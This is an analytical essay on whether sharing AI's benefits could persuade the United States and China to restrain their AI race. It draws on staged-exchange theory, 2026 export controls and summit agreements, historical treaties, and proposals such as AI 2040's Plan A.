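Duncan Snidal found that concern about relative gains can seriously obstruct cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If several sellers offered equally good chips, for example, an American refusal to sell would mostly give the business to someone else. AI has only two leading powers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

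Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less, even between two states, if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, unequal gains may be a smaller obstacle than they appear.

### Splitting a deal into small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a way for two parties to cooperate without much trust. Two donors each promise a large gift to charity on condition that the other gives as much. Whoever pays first might be cheated. If the donors pay in small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment.

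Rivals can use staged exchange in the same way. In a series of 20 exchanges, for example, each side might hand over something it values at 3 and the other values at 5, so both gain 2 each time. A side that cheats saves 3 at once but loses 2 on every exchange that would have followed, so it does better to keep its word as long as it expects at least two more exchanges.

In the last exchange, neither side has anything to lose by cheating, so neither will deliver. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the second-last exchange either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. If both sides are certain of the end date, the deal may never begin. Uncertainty about the end date helps, and in this example both sides should keep delivering if they always see at least a 60% chance of another exchange.

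Later models explain why the steps often start small and grow. In Joel Watson's work, partners who are unsure of each other begin with low stakes and raise them as they learn whom to trust. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas found that when nobody can reverse a step, cooperation has to build gradually and may stop short of the level that would be best for both sides.

Kept promises are evidence that a partner is trustworthy only to the extent that an untrustworthy partner would probably have broken them. If an untrustworthy partner had a 20% chance of cheating at each step, ten kept promises should raise confidence that a partner is trustworthy from 50% to about 90%. But a partner planning to cheat only when the stakes are high enough would also keep the first ten promises, so keeping them would not be evidence against such a plan.

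A step that gives one side a decisive lead has the same effect as a final step, because the stronger side no longer needs the remaining planned exchanges. Powell (1996) links the risk of war to the mismatch between how benefits are currently divided and how power is distributed. When the mismatch is small, a state would gain too little by force to make up for its losses in fighting. A sudden jump in AI capability could make the mismatch large before the rivals had time to renegotiate.

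Staged exchange needs benefits that a supplier can stop delivering, like the yearly oil deliveries that helped sustain North Korea's nuclear freeze. A country cannot easily take back a chip it has sold. Access to chips in a data centre abroad is easier to cut off, so a supplier could renew it month by month in return for inspections. However, a customer keeps any model it trains on rented chips. The supplier would be safer renting out chips only for running existing models, if it could check how the customer was using them.

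### Who had gained from AI by late 2026

The gains so far are real but unequal, and some have gone directly to users. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest improvement among beginners. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, using Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than they had in all of 2025. These are large improvements in particular jobs, and they don't show how much richer whole countries have become.

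American companies lead in revenue as well as computing power, although OpenAI still loses money. In May, Anthropic thought that Chinese AI companies had too little revenue and capital to pay for the computing power they needed.

Chinese companies' AI models have gained users abroad because they are cheap and improving, and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Foreign users promise nothing in return for them, so the models can spread wealth without giving anyone a reason for restraint. Anthropic says that businesses have adopted these models more slowly than closed ones, and that Chinese developers now tend to keep their best models to themselves.

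Some promises to spread the benefits of AI also don't require signatories to slow down or give up a lead. One example is the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a voluntary pledge to train workers and help ensure that the benefits are widely shared.

### Chip sales and export controls

While these gains were arriving, American controls on chip sales to China tightened, though not steadily. The United States has been expanding them since October 2022, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

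Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department restricted this on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their advanced chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

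The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule on remote access restricts the kind of access that would be easiest to offer in stages. Officials could still use the rule in a staged deal by granting licences in return for Chinese restraint. But in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau presented it only as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

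The best AI chip that Washington allowed Chinese companies to buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind.

If that explanation is right, China was giving up a lot for independence. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that depending on American chips would make China easy to pressure. But Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November, which would have reduced their need for the H200. The lack of orders is therefore only moderate evidence that China distrusts the offer.

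China proposed controls of its own on 16 October. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of some, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. China could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.

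Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the changes routine and said they targeted no particular country (China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026).

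Both governments allowed trade in much of their technology but tried to withhold the parts most likely to give a rival the lead. Concern about relative gains would produce this pattern, but there are other reasons for it. The Chinese ministry also wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. The draft also includes 12 solar technologies, which suggests China was protecting commercial as well as military advantages.

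The success of Chinese AI did not make Beijing more willing to share it. Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, reported in July that China was considering tighter controls after Kimi K3 did well on a benchmark. The United States had gone further in June, when it asked Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it soon lifted.

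The two countries have also offered AI's benefits to separate groups of partners. Tanner and colleagues report that Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. These groups may spread wealth widely and still intensify the rivalry if each power uses them to win partners from the other.

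### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments spoke of stability in May, but Liu compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that the two governments meant different things by it. Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) that, before the May summit, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. After the summit, the Heritage Foundation judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was unchanged.

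At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what the Trump administration calls super intelligence, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

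According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this included not launching any major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The American rule on remote access to chips also took effect on 19 November.

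### Whether shared gains or shared danger brought them together

The subjects of these agreements suggest that danger mattered more than AI's benefits. Incident channels, crisis communications and human control of weapons reduce the risk of an accident or an unintended war. The dialogue may cover benefits, but none of the reported agreements provides for sharing them. Bessent also separated the military understanding from the competition over AI, and said in the same interview that American companies needed to stay ahead.

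US Treasury Secretary Bessent had concentrated on setting up the incident channel before the September summit, and his department helped write the November chip rule. American officials evidently saw no contradiction between cooperating to avoid accidents and making it harder for China to catch up. An incident channel does not give China a better model, so the United States can agree to one without worrying much about relative gains.

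Not everyone thinks a common fear of AI led to the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw the planned dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing, not easing, because both governments were also tightening their control over advanced AI. Anthropic had argued in May that safety talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. The talks went ahead without the lead of one to two years it wanted, but they have produced little so far.

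Shared gains from ordinary trade may have helped Trump and Xi to keep meeting, and they also had the dangers of AI to discuss. Bessent said that the United States did not want to separate its economy from China's. The two governments have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, including farm products and consumer goods. They chose goods that they consider non-strategic, meaning goods that have little effect on the balance of power.

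Three years of modest growth are weak evidence of how governments would behave after a tenfold expansion, when a conflict could destroy far more wealth. But both governments tightened their controls as AI became more useful, which counts against the idea that early gains will soon ease the rivalry. A better test would be a deal that gave China a year of licensed computing in return for inspections of its largest training runs, with renewal depending on the results. The agreements reported from the three summits include nothing like that.

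## What separated the promises that worked from those that failed

No government has yet tried to secure restraint in AI by offering a share of its benefits, so the closest evidence comes from other promises. The table compares four historical offers with two ways of sharing AI profits. The nuclear row covers only the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the Baruch Plan never took effect and Atoms for Peace asked for almost no restraint.

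| Arrangement | Sacrifice and its timing | Promised benefit and its timing | Who could cancel | Could others check compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, on joining | Peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks, with no fixed dates | Any member, on three months' notice | Yes for members without the bomb, hardly for the nuclear powers | Almost no members left |
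| Shared missile defence (1986) | All ballistic missiles, by 1996 | The benefits of an American shield, after 1996 | A later president or Congress | Only partly, since full access would have shown how to defeat the shield | No agreement |
| Agreed Framework (1994) | Plutonium production within a month, existing plants and fuel much later | Oil within three months, reactors by about 2003 | Either government | Yes for the frozen plants, not for secret uranium work | The freeze held for about eight years, and nobody finished a reactor |
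| Ozone fund (1990) | Ozone-destroying chemicals, with CFC limits from 1999 to 2010 | Conversion costs, from 1991 | Donors could stop paying, and members could leave but would lose trade | Yes, through audits and later air measurements | Countries phased out 99.5% of the chemicals |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | Investors' returns above the cap, once they reached it | Profits above the cap for a nonprofit, with no date | OpenAI, if two state attorneys general did not object | Barely, since later caps were private | Ordinary shares replaced it in 2025 |
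| Shares in AI companies for the public or rivals (proposed) | Part of each company, when the shares change hands | A claim on future profits that owners could sell earlier | The company's home government | Yes, since ownership is easy to verify | Still only proposals |

The ozone fund worked best. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted, although American alliances probably did more than the promise of nuclear energy to keep countries from building weapons. The Agreed Framework worked for a while, and the other two promises failed. OpenAI's cap required nothing of rivals, so it can show only whether a promise to share survives, not whether it would persuade them to hold back. Public shares and the Windfall Clause have no results yet.

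### Five possible explanations

Most of the results fit the idea that promises work when some of the benefits arrive early. The ozone fund started paying eight years before developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs. North Korea's freeze lasted while the oil kept coming, whereas the reactors, the missile shield and the profits above OpenAI's cap were all years away and never arrived. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits only if its early benefit was security, since most members never got nuclear electricity. That reading is reasonable, but almost any deal that lasted can be said to have had some early benefit, which makes the explanation hard to refute. India is a clear exception, because it received a research reactor early and used the plutonium for a bomb test. Early delivery therefore seems to help mainly when the supplier can stop providing the benefit.

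The size of the temptation to break a promise at each step seems to matter as much as the penalty for breaking it. The promises that failed carried little penalty. A later American president could have kept the shield, Washington had put no money of its own into the North Korean reactors, and OpenAI was able to change its cap when investors wanted it gone. But the promises that lasted carried no great penalty either. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons without losing the treaty, and donors could have underpaid the ozone fund with little direct penalty. Those donors had little to gain from underpaying, because each payment was small and withholding one would have put the next cut in ozone-depleting chemicals at risk.

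All three promises that collapsed or never began lacked checks on both sides, which supports that explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against it, because inspectors check only the countries without the bomb. The ozone treaty's checks were also imperfect, but the treaty survived because the illegal CFC-11 production they missed did limited harm. A narrower explanation fits better, that a promise works only if others can detect cheating before it does serious damage, which with AI might mean within months.

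Rich countries were happy to pay for refrigerator factories partly because the factories would not strengthen a rival. American officials struggled to find a safe way to share a missile shield partly because sharing it could. But this difference does not explain which agreements lasted after countries signed them. Fuel oil added little to North Korea's military power, yet that deal collapsed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted even though some civilian nuclear help probably made weapons more likely. Harmless rewards may make a government more willing to offer a deal without making the deal more durable.

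Both of the lasting treaties also had a penalty for staying out. Countries outside the ozone treaty faced trade restrictions, and countries that sought nuclear weapons risked losing fuel, exports and American protection. But the Soviet Union still refused when it faced a penalty, which was that Reagan intended to build the shield whether or not it agreed. North Korea signed under the threat of war and later cheated. Penalties may also work less well for AI. Both lasting treaties had many members that could together exclude an outsider, but the United States and China are each too important for the rest of the world to exclude easily.

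### How much so few cases can prove

Only four of these arrangements called for restraint. If all five explanations were unrelated to the results, and each had a 50% chance of matching any given case, each would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four, and there would be a 28% chance that at least one did. Two of the explanations also had to be adjusted to fit the cases better, which makes them less impressive.

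A more serious problem is that some deals may get good terms because they are easy to make. Replacing CFCs was cheap and threatened nobody's security, so donors could afford to pay early and members could accept weak checks on compliance. Early payment would probably not have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb.

Three conditions still seem worth applying to AI. The benefits should start early and be easy to stop, neither side should gain much by cheating at any one step, and others should be able to detect cheating in time to respond. The main reason to trust them is that they also follow from the theory of staged exchange and from models in which rivals watch each other and adjust. The historical cases alone would not justify much confidence.

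### What countries could share

The most thorough work on sharing AI's benefits internationally is by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They divide what a leading country could share into three kinds:

- the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and training methods
- access to finished AI systems
- money, such as part of companies' profits or of tax revenue

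Like Armstrong and colleagues, they argue that a credible promise to share could slow a race by making losing less harmful. They also point out that sharing could have the opposite effect. In some models of AI competition, giving technology to a country that is behind can bring it close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Access to AI systems run on the developer's own computers looks most promising under the three conditions, because it can start now and the supplier can withdraw it. Payments are also easy to stop, but AI companies have few profits to share yet. Training methods are the riskiest to share, because the supplier can't take them back once another country has learned them.

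However, the supplier's ability to withdraw access makes it safer to offer but may also put off the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could withdraw benefits that other countries had planned around, leaving them more dependent than before, or coerce those countries by threatening to do so. A rival such as China might therefore turn down access that it could lose at any time, just as it may have ordered few American chips for fear of depending on them. Access would be a stronger reason for restraint if each side supplied something the other needed.

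The report's example of sharing in a low-trust setting is much more modest. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Both sides benefit immediately, and a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. Like the 2026 agreements on AI incidents, this sharing reduces a common danger without requiring anyone to give up a lead.

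Much of this research is about poorer countries rather than rivals. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk help such as digital infrastructure, and they expect programmes aimed at competing states to face greater political and security problems. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that rivalry between the United States and China affects who receives AI's benefits. The main questions about sharing benefits with rivals are still open. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leave to future research whether benefit sharing could help countries move from threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects to a verified agreement.

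### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would build AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. *The Hopium Wars*, a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the central passage. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and would offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to a growing group of countries that support its strategy to promote democracy.

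Countries that joined could receive benefits during the race. China would receive nothing until it stopped competing, and would face tighter limits on chips in the meantime. Amodei hopes that as more countries join, the remaining autocracies will find it better to accept the same bargain. The ozone treaty grew in a similar way, but no country had to accept a rival's military superiority to join.

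Amodei describes nothing that would stop the coalition from breaking its promise once it was ahead. Breaking it might be harder for a coalition than for a single government, because some members could object. But outsiders could do little to enforce the promise, and most of the decisive technology might belong to one member, the United States. Reagan's offer to share missile defence had the same weakness.

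The benefits might also frighten the government they were meant to attract. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* reads the proposal as using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, then using the same technology to defeat their censorship and help make them democratic. Chinese leaders who read it that way would see the offer as a threat to their rule.

Tegmark's main objection is that if the United States races China to build AI that matches humans at everything, "the only winners will be machines". Amodei has partly answered this in later essays. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". If powerful AI is inevitable, refusing to race would not prevent it and might only change who builds it. By late 2026 Amodei was also calling for a legal speed limit, which partly meets Tegmark's concern,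 though he still opposed a pause. None of this explains why China should believe the coalition's promise.

### Plan A's shared delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out Plan A, a scenario it recommends but does not forecast. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project writes that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

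In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country begins the deal by declaring its computing power, and the world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that leading companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though they do not have to release the weights. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), both countries then raise a common limit on AI's abilities at the same rate.

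China would therefore receive valuable research years before superintelligence, and time to catch up. Other countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Much of the abundance would also arrive before superintelligence. In the scenario, AI at the level of top human experts funds a dividend for every American that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. This would greatly shorten the timing gap, but only after rivals had agreed to stop racing.

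Inspectors from each country would monitor the other's data centres. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The cost looks small. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion and say verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

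The two countries would also deter violations by building new data centres within each other's reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, China would expect the United States to seize its data centres in Canada, so it would destroy the chips there first. The United States would do the same in Mongolia. This penalty, unlike a fixed fine, would grow as each economy came to depend more on those chips.

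Plan A does well on early benefits and timely checks, but the benefits would strengthen a rival and be hard to take back. China would keep every training method it had learned even if it left the deal the next day. This is acceptable under the plan because the goal is to keep the two countries roughly level, so that neither can win. The same goal applies to economic growth. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's. To prevent such a gap from starting another arms race, countries would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that everyone could monitor.

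Critics doubt that both governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to China, such as American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to grant. If the deal kept a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections would not remove this same concern about relative gains.

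A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's computing power. A government might also threaten to do this for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain if both countries' data centres were destroyed. The critique also argues that China would probably see no need for the deal, because it trails America in AI models by only about eight months, by the critique's estimate, and leads in many other technologies.

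One of Plan A's authors replied that even a deal without such procedures would improve on the present situation, and invited others to suggest better ones. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but thought the United States would then have more. That is true, but both governments must want a deal at the same time. They might if they were nearly level and both feared losing control of AI.

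Plan A puts its own chance of happening at 3% to 15%, Friedman reports, and the chance that such a deal would fail or be impaired within ten years at about 48%, or about 6% a year. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He cites the fragility of such deals as a reason not to delay AI for much longer than Plan A does. Like Drexler's drafted agreements, Plan A may be most useful if a crisis suddenly makes governments look for a plan.

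### A promise not to abuse a lead

Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure a rival that it would not use powerful AI to destroy it. They do not ask the United States to share wealth or slow down. Some of the measures they suggest could begin now. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say before a first strike and more information about secret AI weapons. They think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might be enough.

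Their analysis explains why a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not reassure anyone. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 50 and would lose 10 if its rival started a preventive war. If it can avoid the war by giving up 5 to make a peaceful gesture, it will do so and later gain the 50. A peaceful government would also give up the 5, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word is more useful, but in this example it would have to be at least 50 to stop an aggressive government from seeking domination.

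To create a penalty that large, Patell and Guest consider placing American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States would lose little by keeping its word, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, and the United States could add chips as its economy grew. But a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back, so the host would have to destroy them as soon as an attack began.

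Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. Rivals would also have to verify that the United States was not secretly building unrestricted replacements. They call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

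Of the three conditions, this approach does best at limiting the temptation to cheat, at least if the forfeited chips are valuable enough. It offers little early benefit beyond reassurance, which may not last once the officials who gave it leave office.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would be in America's own interest, because a preventive war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their answer to the objection that reassuring an adversary is an unnecessary concession. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also consider preventive war especially plausible if countries cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. A president who saw little risk of such a war would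 have much less reason to accept the limits that Patell and Guest propose.
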